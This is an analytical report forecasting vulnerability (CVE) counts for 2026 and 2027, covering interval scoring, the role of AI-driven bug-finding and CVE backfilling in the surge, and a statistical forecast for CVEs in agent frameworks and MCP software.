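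How far CVE counts exceeded the forecast early in the year depends on the baseline. There were 20,293 CVEs from January to April, 46.3% more than the monthly forecasts predicted. Spreading the annual median of 59,427 evenly over the year gives about 19,500 for those four months, and the actual count was only 4% higher. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reported the 46.3% alongside the annual median, although that percentage is measured against the monthly forecasts.

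In June, Gamblin and Leverett raised FIRST's projection to roughly 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). This is close to the 65,632 Gamblin had calculated in May by applying exponential smoothing to daily counts through April. Gamblin warned that the model assumed current publishing conditions would continue. The table compares his monthly projections with the counts in Epoch AI's table.

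| Month in 2026 | Projected in May | Published | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 28% |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 42% |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 69% |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 123% |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 160% |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 194% |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 208% |

Exponential smoothing had adjusted to the higher level of March and April but predicted almost no further growth, while AI bug-finding was pushing the count up every month. When FIRST published its update in mid-June, May's count was available and was 28% above the projection. A forecaster who refitted the model every month would have repeatedly raised the annual forecast, but probably too slowly.

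### The count passes 100,000

Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning. Judging by its monthly figures, Epoch AI's count passed 100,000 around 20 November. The CVE Program took almost 19 years to publish its first 100,000 records. It reached that total on 24 April 2018, according to Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018).

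Zero Day Clock lists 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months of the year. Subtracting this from the November counts gives the number added since the end of August, and extending that rate over the remaining 48 days gives a projected total for the year.

| November count | Added in 74 days | Per day | Projected 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 100,222 | 42,339 | 572 | About 127,700 |
| CVE.ICU, 97,664 | 39,781 | 538 | About 123,500 |

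Both rows combine counts from two sources, which could distort the daily rate. Epoch AI's table avoids that problem and shows 540 CVEs a day from September to November. Its total was 109,348 on 5 December, 8,325 below the top of FIRST's interval (117,673). At 540 a day, the total will pass the top of the interval around 21 December and end the year at about 123,400.

For the total to stay within the interval, publication would have to drop to about 320 CVEs a day, the pace of July. A holiday lull is unlikely to be enough, because even a fall like the one in 2024, when the December count was 14% lower than November's, would still put this year's total at about 120,800, above the interval. In 2025, December had many more CVEs than November. FIRST's total for 2025 was also higher than the other counts, so its total for 2026 probably will be too.

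### How to score a forecast

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain nine outcomes in ten, so one miss doesn't prove that the method is bad. Annual forecasts take many years to provide enough evidence to judge a method. Over ten years, intervals that each had only a 70% chance of containing the outcome would still capture at least nine of the ten outcomes about 15% of the time.

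Monthly forecasts provide more outcomes to check, but their errors aren't independent. The errors across the seven months in the table of Gamblin's projections all come from one missed change in trend. Some forecasts are also missing. In October 2025, FIRST apologised because its volunteers hadn't managed to issue one for the previous quarter. If forecasters tend to skip difficult periods, their coverage will look better than it is.

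Coverage alone also rewards useless forecasts, since a range from zero to ten million would never miss. The interval score therefore combines width with a penalty for missing. For a 90% interval from l to u and an outcome x:

> score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, here 2 / 0.10 = 20. With this multiplier, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper bound by one CVE always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 20 if the outcome lies above the bound. The increase and the expected reduction are equal when the chance of a higher outcome is 5%, which is where the upper end of a 90% interval should be.

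FIRST's interval for 2026 is 87,661 CVEs wide. If the year ends at 123,000, the total will be 5,327 above the top of the interval, so the score will be 87,661 + 20 × 5,327 = 194,201. The table also includes an invented, more confident forecaster.

| 90% interval | Score if the total is 60,000 | Score if the total is 123,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST, 30,012 to 117,673 | 87,661 | 194,201 |
| Invented, 50,000 to 70,000 | 20,000 | 1,080,000 |

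The narrow interval would have scored more than four times better in a normal year, but it scores more than five times worse in 2026. FIRST's range was too wide to help security teams much with planning, but it reflected what was known in February far more accurately than the median alone. A percentage error on the median would not show this, because it ignores the interval.

A forecast's score depends on whose vulnerability count is used. Edwards' 95% interval for 2025 is 10,281 wide, and the score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the count falls outside it. Leverett's total of 49,972 falls inside the interval, so Edwards scores 10,281. CVE.ICU's total falls outside it by 525, which raises his score to 31,281. Forecasters can avoid disputes over which count to use by naming the source in advance.

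Percentage errors also work poorly for small counts. If a package has no CVEs in a period, calculating the error requires dividing by zero, and if it has one, a forecast of two is 100% wrong. *Vulnerability Forecasting* repeats earlier researchers' warning against using percentage errors for such series. The interval score can still be calculated when the outcome is zero, so it is better suited to agent software, where many individual packages have no CVEs for months.

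## How has AI bug-finding changed the counts?

CVE publication quadrupled between January and November 2026, and AI search is probably the main cause. Until April, though, almost all of the net increase came from two organisations that had expanded their CVE numbering to include old advisories. This matters for forecasting because the backlog of old advisories will run out, but better searching can keep raising the count as long as there are flaws to find.

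### New numbers for old flaws

Gamblin compared the output of individual CNAs in the first four months of 2025 and 2026. The table shows his figures for GitHub and VulnCheck alongside the totals in Epoch AI's monthly data.

| CVEs published from January to April | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| All other CNAs | 15,130 | 15,114 | −16 |
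| Total | 15,941 | 20,264 | +4,323 |

GitHub had enlarged its advisory review team and begun giving CVE numbers to advisories that had only GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck assigned numbers to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. Many of these flaws were already public, so their new records aren't new discoveries. Gamblin doesn't separate old flaws from new ones, so the two organisations' 4,339 extra CVEs are an upper limit on how many came from backfilling old flaws.

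The flat row for other CNAs combines large increases and decreases. Patchstack published 1,391 fewer CVEs than a year earlier and MITRE 530 fewer, while VulDB, the Linux kernel team, Chrome and Mozilla together published 1,312 more. Gamblin attributes part of Mozilla's increase to AI search. AI could therefore have been adding hundreds of records by the spring, but the declines elsewhere were large enough to offset them.

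Similar jumps have happened before. Rapid7 (2018) attributed part of a sharp rise in 2017 to new CNAs, although established CNAs had also assigned more CVE numbers. According to Epoch AI, the Linux kernel team became a CNA in February 2024 and then assigned CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes.

### The rise after April

CNAs published 85,793 CVEs from May to November 2026, up from 26,428 in the same months of 2025. If GitHub and VulnCheck had kept adding CVEs at their spring rate, about 1,085 a month above their 2025 levels, they would account for only 13% of that increase. They would have needed to add 13 times as many a month to explain all of November's increase. Other CNAs may also have started assigning CVEs to more vulnerabilities, but an expansion of that size would be hard to miss.

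A narrower count gives better evidence that the search for bugs had changed. Epoch AI tracks High and Critical CVEs from 21 notable organisations, mostly large vendors and major open-source projects. The count includes GitHub only for flaws in its own products and excludes VulnCheck, so their campaigns to assign CVE numbers can't explain a rise. Epoch AI first estimated June's count at more than 3.5 times the earlier monthly record. As organisations scored and amended old entries, that record rose from about 440 to 490, lowering June's ratio to just over three. Epoch AI's updated figures put July at about 2,500, or five times the earlier record.

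The timing fits an AI explanation. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities without human guidance. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI opened a similar programme a month later. Anthropic had used the model on real software before the announcement, which may have added to March's count. Epoch AI cautions that people may also have become more interested in looking for bugs, with or without the new models.

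Microsoft published an average of about 100 advisories a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Dontje (2026) in *There's only so much code*. June's release had 204, and Microsoft also took 360 fixes for Chromium, the code underlying its Edge browser. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft June 2026 Patch Tuesday*, treats the Chromium total as a sign that AI tools were being used. But even if each of October's 1,415 advisories had its own CVE number, they would make up only 8% of that month's CVEs, so most of the surge came from outside Microsoft.

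Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, Greig reports, an increase of 113%. Epoch AI's totals for the same months are 4,275 and 12,252, an increase of 187%. The growth rates probably differ because the two organizations select or date records differently. Neither series shows who or what found each flaw, and Google gives reasons other than AI for part of the rise. Flaws that it rates high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google attributed this increase to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors publishing in concentrated cycles.

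### How much of the rise is due to AI?

According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI search drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Yet VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, or 0.5% of the 93,450 published in the year to that date.

The two statements are compatible because one covers everyone who searches with AI and the other covers a single company. But the number of other flaws known to be AI-found is also small. By the middle of the year, Garrity, who compiled the 442, had identified 1,061 flaws found with AI, which is at most 3% of the CVEs published in the first half. If Bressers is right, almost all AI-found flaws lack a visible credit.

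CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery, according to Google's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). A researcher who uses a model to find a flaw can report it under their own name. Large vendors search their own code, and outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026). If Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows with Anthropic's model, the CVE record need not mention Anthropic or AI.

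One CVE record can also cover several discoveries. Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148 and 271 that it fixed in Firefox 150, according to Gamblin. Mozilla published only 176 CVEs of any kind from January to April, so at least 95 of the 271 had no CVE number of their own by the end of April.

Delay hides many more. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what its models find in open-source software, and VulnCheck tracked how it changed over eight weeks:

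| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

VulnCheck gives the number of duplicates as 1,654 elsewhere on the same page. In either case, someone else may get credit for a flaw that one of Anthropic's models also found.

Most of the ledger's entries are candidates that nobody has checked by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but the rate was much lower for reports that its new scanning service sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports, curl's maintainers confirmed six as low-severity flaws, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities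 and had nine left to assess, so they had confirmed 24% of the 25 they had decided. Cornelißen considers some of VulnCheck's criticism justified, but argues that some of it rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

Applying the two rates to the ledger, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, gives about 8,600 to 33,800 genuine flaws. The true number is probably well above the lower figure, because many people had already searched curl, which makes it a poor guide to the average project. Even the higher figure equals only two months of CVE publication at November's pace, so Anthropic's own open-source searches could noticeably raise the count but could not have caused the surge alone.

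Subtraction gives a rough check of Bressers's claim. From January to November, CNAs published 63,700 more CVEs than a year earlier. If GitHub and VulnCheck kept assigning extra CVE numbers at their early rate, those make up about 12,000 of the increase, or 19%. For AI search to explain most of the rise, it would have to account for about three-fifths of the remaining 51,700. That is plausible, because several large vendors' counts jumped suddenly after years of slow growth, but the remainder also reflects extra human effort, newly written software and numbering by other CNAs.

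A required field for the method of discovery in CVE records would help show how much AI bug-finding has changed the counts, provided that vendors also filled it in for flaws their own staff found. A quicker option would be to draw 400 CVEs at random from one month and ask the finders whether a model had first pointed to the flaw. If everyone answered, the estimated share of flaws found this way would be accurate to within about five percentage points. As a separate check, researchers could date each flaw from the commit that introduced it, since using AI to search old code should turn up older flaws than usual.

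The known AI-found flaws are a poor sample for judging severity, so they give forecasters little reason to assume that AI search will make the average flaw in agent software more severe. Half of those Google identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws, but Google thinks this mostly reflects where research programmes direct their agents. The six that curl's maintainers confirmed were all of low severity.

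### The case for a peak

Cisco Talos expects the surge to end. Dontje argues that AI is working through a finite backlog of old code, built up over decades in widely used products. Once developers have fixed that code and check new code with AI before release, fewer flaws will be left to publish.

Talos's precedent is the format-string flaw, in which a program treats outside text as instructions for formatting its output. Hinton reports that this class emerged in 2000 and that discoveries climbed until 2005, then declined. The comparison is weaker than it looks because format-string flaws were one new kind of mistake, which developers could learn to avoid. Talos says that AI has only found more flaws of known classes, so developers have no single habit to change. If AI-found flaws did follow the same timetable, they would not peak until about 2031.

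The monthly data offer some support for a peak. The table converts Epoch AI's totals into daily rates, because the months differ in length.

| Month in 2026 | CVEs per day | Change from previous month | Critical CVEs in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 315 | +21% | 1,313 |
| August | 395 | +26% | 1,814 |
| September | 497 | +26% | 1,557 |
| October | 548 | +10% | 1,609 |
| November | 574 | +5% | 1,439 |

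Growth slowed sharply in October and November, and the number of Critical flaws has been below its August level ever since. Missing scores probably don't explain the decline. November had 802 more unscored records than August, and almost half of those would have to be Critical to close the gap. We would see this pattern if searchers looked for the most damaging flaws first.

But the two-month slowdown is more likely due to a backlog than a shortage of flaws left to find. People have to confirm, repair and publish each flaw, and their capacity has not grown as fast as the models' output. Anthropic's ledger gained almost 12,000 findings in eight weeks and only 15 fixes. In late October, curl's maintainers began requiring low- and medium-severity reports to go straight to a public issue list because they could no longer handle them all in private. If old code were running out of flaws, the ledger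 should have stopped growing before the CVE count did.

### New code and better models

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) use security researcher Dan Geer's distinction between sparse vulnerabilities, where each repair leaves noticeably fewer for attackers, and dense ones, where one more repair hardly matters. They wrote a program that creates a module with five flaws every time it runs, to show that the supply of vulnerabilities has no limit in principle. After k runs, the program has 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, each of which could qualify for its own CVE number.

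The proof is of little use to a forecaster because nobody publishes the kind of software it applies to. In practice, new code brings new vulnerabilities that replace the fixed ones, as happened in OpenBSD.

Better models also let searchers find more of the existing stock of flaws. The clearest case is Firefox, where one Anthropic model had found 22 flaws before a newer one found 271 more, most or all of them in old code. The second search may have covered more of the browser or run for longer, so the better model may not explain the whole increase. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, also rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. A program that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain many flaws that the next one can find.

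A simple model shows how these forces combine. Each year searchers find a fraction f of the latent flaws, developers repair what searchers find, and new code adds N flaws:

> latent flaws next year = latent flaws × (1 − f) + N

Suppose there are 10,000 latent flaws, searchers have been finding 10% a year, and new code adds 1,000 a year. The count is steady at 1,000. Then AI arrives. In the first three columns below, searchers suddenly find 40% a year. In the last, the models improve in stages, so searchers find 20%, 40% and 60% in the first three years and 80% from then on. (These numbers are invented.)

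| Flaws found | No new flaws | 1,000 new flaws a year | 2,000 new flaws a year | 1,000 new a year, improving models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Year 2 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 3,600 |
| Year 3 | 1,440 | 2,080 | 2,720 | 3,840 |
| Year 4 | 864 | 1,648 | 2,432 | 2,848 |
| Year 5 | 518 | 1,389 | 2,259 | 1,370 |
| Eventually | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The yearly count eventually equals the number of new flaws added each year, whatever the value of f. Better searching finds flaws sooner and leaves fewer for attackers to find, but it can't permanently raise the yearly count unless developers also add more flaws. Talos is therefore right that a surge from old code must fade. Gradual improvement in the models delays the peak by two years in this example, and if the number of new flaws doubles, the count never returns to its old level.

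Talos's prediction of a decline depends mainly on whether AI checks before release can remove flaws faster than AI helps developers write them. A flaw that a developer catches before release never becomes a CVE, so wide use of these checks would lower N directly. Anthropic's new service offers open-source projects free periodic scans, but projects have to sign up, and many small MCP servers have no active maintainer to do so.

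### Signs of AI authorship in MCP servers

If AI-written code contained more flaws, MCP servers would be a natural place to see it, because many are new and small. Oliveira and Fiser looked for signs of AI-written code in the repositories they had scanned for vulnerabilities. They checked GitHub's record of contributions by AI bots and looked for habits that they associated with language models, such as emoji in the code, decorative dividers and far too many error handlers.

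| Sign of AI authorship | All 19,077 repositories | 68 with confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity by AI bots | 8.3% | 3% |
| Habits in the code | At least 20% | 42.6% |

The two measures give opposite results. In the bot records, repositories with AI help appear less likely to have a confirmed flaw, but the 3% represents only two repositories, and about six would be expected if AI made no difference. That gap could easily be chance. The records also omit code that developers generate with AI and submit under their own names.

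The second row is more striking. Taken at face value, it means repositories with AI habits were about three times as likely to have a confirmed flaw as the rest. But Oliveira and Fiser don't state which habits a repository needed to be counted in the 42.6%. Their 20% estimate for all repositories looks at the habits one at a time, and one of them, unused imports, appears in 50.3% of repositories. If any single habit was enough, at least 50.3% of all repositories would count, compared with 42.6% of the vulnerable ones, and the vulnerable repositories would look less AI-written than average. Program size could also explain some of the difference, since longer programs have more room for both emoji and mistakes.

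These data can't show whether AI writes worse code than people do. AI could still increase the number of new flaws by helping developers write more code of the same quality. Oliveira and Fiser report that operations by AI bots on GitHub rose from 175,996 in January 2025 to 1,007,487 in October. They also report a rise from 0.05% to 1.1% of all activity, but the counts and percentages are consistent only if total activity on GitHub fell by about three-quarters, so the counts are safer to use. The counts measure activity, not lines of code, and part of the increase may come from bots that review code.

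### What drove the rise in agent software?

According to Markovic, Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, over 1,500 of them in 2026. The monthly average rose almost fourfold, from at most 48 in 2025 to at least 187 in 2026. Half of the 2026 flaws affect frameworks for building and running agents, such as Flowise and Langflow.

CVEs for all software rose by 79% between the same periods in Epoch AI's data. If flaws in AI-related software had risen at the same rate, there would have been about 86 a month. Factors particular to AI software therefore account for more than half of its 2026 count. The likely factors are the growth in code, the attention a fashionable technology attracts, and campaigns to assign CVE numbers, which affect open-source projects most.

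Late numbering could account for 42% of OpenClaw's 401 CVEs, if all 170 of the advisories that VulnCheck found without CVE numbers later received them. Those flaws were new in 2026, so numbering them late did not add flaws from earlier years to the 2026 total. For older frameworks, GitHub's backfilling could have moved flaws from 2024 or 2025 into that total.

The best evidence of AI bug-finding comes from MCP servers. Sun and colleagues built an AI-driven program that found about as many CVEs as the team could collect and reproduce from everyone else. The program's share of all MCP flaws must be below half, because the comparison leaves out any CVEs the team couldn't reproduce.

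It is hard to estimate how many flaws the growth in code adds. The 19,000 MCP repositories appeared within a few months, according to Oliveira and Fiser, and downloads of the official development kits quadrupled during 2026. But downloads measure use rather than the amount of code, and researchers may never examine many of the repositories.

Precise shares for the three causes would be misleading even with perfect data, because their effects multiply. If the amount of agent code doubles and so does the chance that somebody finds each flaw, a count of 100 becomes 400. If only one of these had happened, the count would be 200, so each cause appears responsible for 200 of the 300 extra records. OpenClaw's CVEs likewise required both a large new program and people with the means to search it.

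The effect of numbering is the easiest to remove from the counts. A forecaster can count each flaw once, dated by its first public notice, whether that was a GitHub advisory or a CVE record. Old advisories with new numbers then stay in the year they first appeared. Counting flaws in packages that existed before 2026 separately would remove much of the effect of new projects and give a fairer measure of how much harder people and models were searching.

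## What forecast can be made for agent software?

The data support a forecast of about 1,200 CVEs in 2027 for a fixed list of agent software, with a 90% interval from 330 to 4,200. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast discovery will grow. TrendAI's forecast for 2026 had far narrower ranges, and its range for AI software as a whole was probably too low.

### TrendAI's forecast for 2026

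In March 2026, Girnus and colleagues projected 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs for the year, with 350 to 550 in agentic AI and 180 to 280 in MCP servers. TrendAI doesn't appear to have published a 2026 count using the same method, so the forecast can't be tested directly.

A rough substitute is to assume that each category kept its 2025 share of all CVEs. AI-related CVEs made up 4.42% of the total in 2025, and 4.42% of the 100,222 CVEs that VulnCheck had counted by 13 November 2026 is about 4,430. The last column of the table applies the same shares to a full-year total of 123,400, which Epoch AI's monthly counts were on pace to reach as of early December. The resulting category figures are inferred from 2025 shares rather than counted.

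| Category | TrendAI's range for 2026 | Share of all CVEs in 2025 | Implied by 13 November | Implied for the full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 2,800–3,600 | 4.42% | 4,430 | 5,450 |
| Agentic AI | 350–550 | 0.546% | 547 | 674 |
| MCP servers | 180–280 | 0.197% | 198 | 243 |

The full-year count for all AI would fall inside TrendAI's range only if the AI share had dropped to 2.9% or less, which is possible. In *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that six organisations issued two-thirds of the extra CVEs in the first ten months of 2026. Four of them (Oracle, the Linux kernel team, Chrome and Microsoft) mostly number flaws in their own products, and TrendAI would count few of those flaws as AI. But by Google's narrower count, AI-related flaws rose from at most 1.2% of all CVEs in 2025 to at least 2.6% in the first eight months of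 2026. On balance, TrendAI's range for all AI was probably too low.

The same is likely for agentic AI, given that OpenClaw alone has 401 CVEs. The MCP range is harder to judge because the counts differ so much. Forkast's *The structural cost of the MCP security crisis* gives just over 40 CVEs for MCP software by early August 2026, less than half the number TrendAI counted for 2025 alone.

TrendAI probably erred more in the total number of CVEs than in AI's share of them. Girnus and colleagues suggested that AI could exceed 5% of all CVEs in 2026. At exactly 5%, their range for AI CVEs implies 56,000 to 72,000 CVEs across all software, roughly half the likely total.

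TrendAI also gave no probability for its ranges, so even a clear miss is hard to interpret. Suppose the true count is 5,450, which is 1,850 above the top of the range. If TrendAI meant a 90% interval, the interval score is the range's width of 800 plus 20 times the miss, or 37,800. If it meant a 50% interval, the multiplier is 4 and the score is 8,200. The miss would also be weaker evidence of a bad forecast, because a 50% interval is expected to miss half the time.

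### What others expect for 2027

None of the four forecasts discussed here includes a number for agent software. FIRST's median forecast for 2027, published in February 2026, is 51,018 CVEs for all software. At November's pace, CNAs would publish that many in 89 days. Kaspersky expects the rate of discovery to "inevitably keep growing", and *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027* (Lojo, 2026) predicts that discovery could outpace repair. But Cisco Talos expects the surge to end once AI has finished searching old code for vulnerabilities.

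The forecast below is therefore an illustration. Several of its inputs are judgements, and a forecaster who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

### Defining the target

The forecast target is the number of distinct CVE IDs published on the CVE list in 2027 that concern any package in a set fixed on 31 December 2026, excluding IDs rejected by 31 January 2028. The set would contain every agent framework, MCP server, client program and MCP development kit that had received a CVE by the date the set was fixed, plus the 500 most downloaded packages that use an official MCP kit.

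A list limited to MCP servers would miss many MCP flaws. Of the 24 that He and colleagues confirmed, 11 were in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in development kits. Some of the affected products, such as Flowise, are also agent frameworks, so separate forecasts for frameworks and MCP would count some flaws twice.

No published count matches this definition, so the starting figure for 2026 has to be estimated from a similar one. Google counted over 1,500 AI-related flaws from January to August, half of them in frameworks for building and running agents, which gives about 750. The 2026 total would be 1,125 if the monthly number stayed the same for the rest of the year, or about 1,630 if it grew at the same rate as all CVEs. A middle value of 1,350 is a reasonable starting figure.

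The forecast assumes that 60% of agent CVEs in 2027 will concern packages on the list and most of the rest will concern newcomers. OpenClaw, the main newcomer of 2026, has 401 CVEs, or 30% of 1,350, and smaller new projects probably added more.

### Three estimates of growth

If agent software keeps its share of all CVEs, its count will grow as fast as the total. The total for 2027 depends on whether the surge has peaked. Lbath and colleagues drew up a scenario in which AI-driven findings peak and then decline with a half-life of 10 to 24 months, partly modelled on what happened after earlier audits. With a half-life of h months, the average level over the first year of decline is:

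> average level = peak × h / (12 × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−12/h))

This is 68% of the peak for a half-life of 10 months and 85% for 24 months. The table starts from November's rate of 574 CVEs a day. It applies the decline to every CVE, which exaggerates the fall because some CVEs have nothing to do with AI.

| What happens after 2026 | CVEs in 2027, all software |
|---|---|
| The count declines with a half-life of 10 months | 142,000 |
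| The count declines with a half-life of 24 months | 177,000 |
| The count stays at November's rate | 210,000 |
| The count grows by 5% a month, as it did in November | 306,000 |

Even in the first row, 2027 has more CVEs than 2026, because so much of the 2026 growth came late in the year. Old code also doesn't seem to be running out of flaws yet. Lbath and colleagues found that, in software whose age they could establish, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. A central figure of 180,000 CVEs for 2027, 1.46 times the likely total for 2026, gives slightly more weight to a peak because growth slowed in October and November.

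The trend for agent software is steeper. The monthly average in Google's AI-related count rose almost fourfold between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026. Growth that fast seldom repeats, so forecasters often damp it. One way is to take the square root of the growth factor, which turns a fourfold rise into a twofold one. This rule would have overestimated growth after both earlier jumps in TrendAI's AI series. It would have given 67% for 2022, when actual growth was 6%, and 51% for 2025, when actual growth was 35%.

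The remaining estimate treats 2026 as an audit year followed by a plateau. After the TensorFlow audits, AI-related CVEs rose by only 6% the next year, which gives a growth factor of 1.06. OpenClaw offers a more recent example on a scale of weeks. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories by 15 April, beginning with a coordinated audit that produced 73. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by 15 May. Subtracting one from the other gives the pace over time:

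| Period in 2026 | OpenClaw advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 |

The daily number fell by almost two-thirds from its peak, then stayed near the level of the original audit. The record covers only three and a half months, but it fits a plateau better than a return to zero.

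The next table applies the three growth factors to the 1,350 CVEs assumed for 2026. The geometric mean (the cube root of their product) suits growth factors because with it, a doubling and a halving cancel out.

| Method | Growth factor | Agent CVEs in 2027 | On the fixed list (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share of all CVEs | 1.46 | 1,970 | 1,180 |
| Own trend, damped | 2.00 | 2,700 | 1,620 |
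| Plateau after an audit wave | 1.06 | 1,430 | 860 |
| Geometric mean | 1.46 | 1,970 | 1,180 |

The mean matches the constant-share estimate by coincidence. It gives a median forecast of 1,180.

### How wide the interval should be

The three methods give results from 860 to 1,620, but this spread badly understates the uncertainty because all three use the same guess for 2026 and the same 60% figure. Building a better interval starts with a 90% range for each input. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their central values.

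| Input | Low | Central | High | Forecast at the low value | Forecast at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent CVEs in 2026 | 675 | 1,350 | 2,700 | 590 | 2,360 |
| Growth factor for 2027 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 3.9 | 440 | 3,160 |
| Share of flaws in listed packages | 40% | 60% | 90% | 790 | 1,770 |

The low value for 2026 is close to the 674 implied by TrendAI's share for agentic AI. The high value allows for a broader definition, such as the one Kaspersky used to count 935 AI vulnerabilities in one quarter. The high value for growth is another nearly fourfold rise. The low value for growth is close to what would result if agent CVEs stayed at 94 a month through 2026 and then halved every 10 months.

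These ranges run from the central value divided by some factor to the central value multiplied by it. The factors are 2 for the 2026 count, 2.7 for growth and 1.5 for the list. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up:

> (ln 2)² + (ln 2.7)² + (ln 1.5)² = 0.48 + 0.99 + 0.16 = 1.63

The square root of 1.63 is 1.28, and e^1.28 is about 3.6. Dividing and multiplying 1,180 by 3.6 gives the 90% interval of about 330 to 4,200. The upper bound is almost 13 times the lower bound, compared with four times in FIRST's 2026 forecast for all software.

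Growth accounts for about 60% of the 1.63, and the 2026 count accounts for 30%. Whoever draws up the list can remove the 2026 count's share by counting the list's 2026 CVEs before the forecast year begins. If that count came to 1,350, the interval would narrow to about 400 to 3,450. A few days of careful counting would probably improve the forecast more than a better statistical model would.

The growth range may still be too narrow. Applied at the end of 2025, the same three methods would have given growth factors of 1.23 (FIRST's median for all CVEs), 1.88 (the damped trend in TrendAI's agentic category) and 1.06 (the plateau). Their geometric mean is 1.35, which gives a 2026 forecast of 355 agentic AI CVEs, with a range from 131 to 960. A constant share implies 674, which is within the range. If agentic CVEs grew nearly fourfold, like Google's wider AI count, the total would be about 1,030,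 just above the range. One such miss in an extraordinary year is acceptable for a 90% interval, but it is a reason not to narrow the range.

### Severe and exploited flaws

Published estimates of the share of agent flaws rated High or Critical range from TrendAI's 40.5%, which includes unscored CVEs, to He et al.'s 87.5% for MCP. The higher figure covers only 24 flaws and depends on generous ratings. For example, He et al. list the `git_diff` flaw as Critical, but neither GitHub nor NIST scored it that high. Of the 121 advisories for OpenClaw's gateway, through which other programs control the agent, 54 (45%) were High or Critical.

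The trend is also unclear. For all software, Lbath and colleagues report that the share of scored CVEs rated severe rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, even among the same issuers. That counts against the expectation that wider searching lowers the share. But Epoch AI's monthly table shows the share peaking at 61% in August and falling to 51% by November, so the expected decline may have started late.

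If 55% of agent software CVEs are rated High or Critical, with a range of 40% to 75%, the forecast is about 650 such CVEs in 2027, with a 90% interval of roughly 170 to 2,400. Relative to its central estimate, this interval is hardly wider than the one for all agent software CVEs, because the share rated High or Critical can vary much less than the total count.

Forecasts of exploited flaws usually start from VulnCheck's ratio of 1.4% of all CVEs. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's catalogue had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, still about 1.4% of the total. VulnCheck had reported 495 newly exploited flaws for the first half of the year. If the two figures measure the same thing, the monthly rate of exploitation more than doubled after June and kept up with CVE publication, so a fixed ratio is a better guide than it seemed at mid-year.

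Agent software could still differ from the average. GitHub and VulnCheck assign CVE numbers to many flaws in agent software. Gamblin forecast that only 0.6% of GitHub's CVEs and 0.7% of VulnCheck's from May to December 2026 would be "actionable", meaning that they are in CISA's KEV catalogue or have an EPSS probability above 10%. The security company Expel's figure for AI products is higher, at 4.2%. A range from about 0.5% to 4.2% covers all three figures.

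If nearly all exploited flaws are rated High or Critical, an exploitation rate of 1.4% across all CVEs equals about 2.5% of severe ones. Applying that rate to 650 severe flaws gives 16 exploited flaws in VulnCheck's KEV catalogue, with a 90% interval of about 3 to 90. CISA's catalogue would have perhaps half as many, judging by Langflow, for which CISA lists six exploited flaws and VulnCheck lists up to 12.

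The next table shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty, measured by its share of the summed squares.

| Input | All CVEs | High or Critical CVEs | Exploited CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2027 | 60% | 57% | 34% |
| Count in 2026 | 30% | 28% | 16% |
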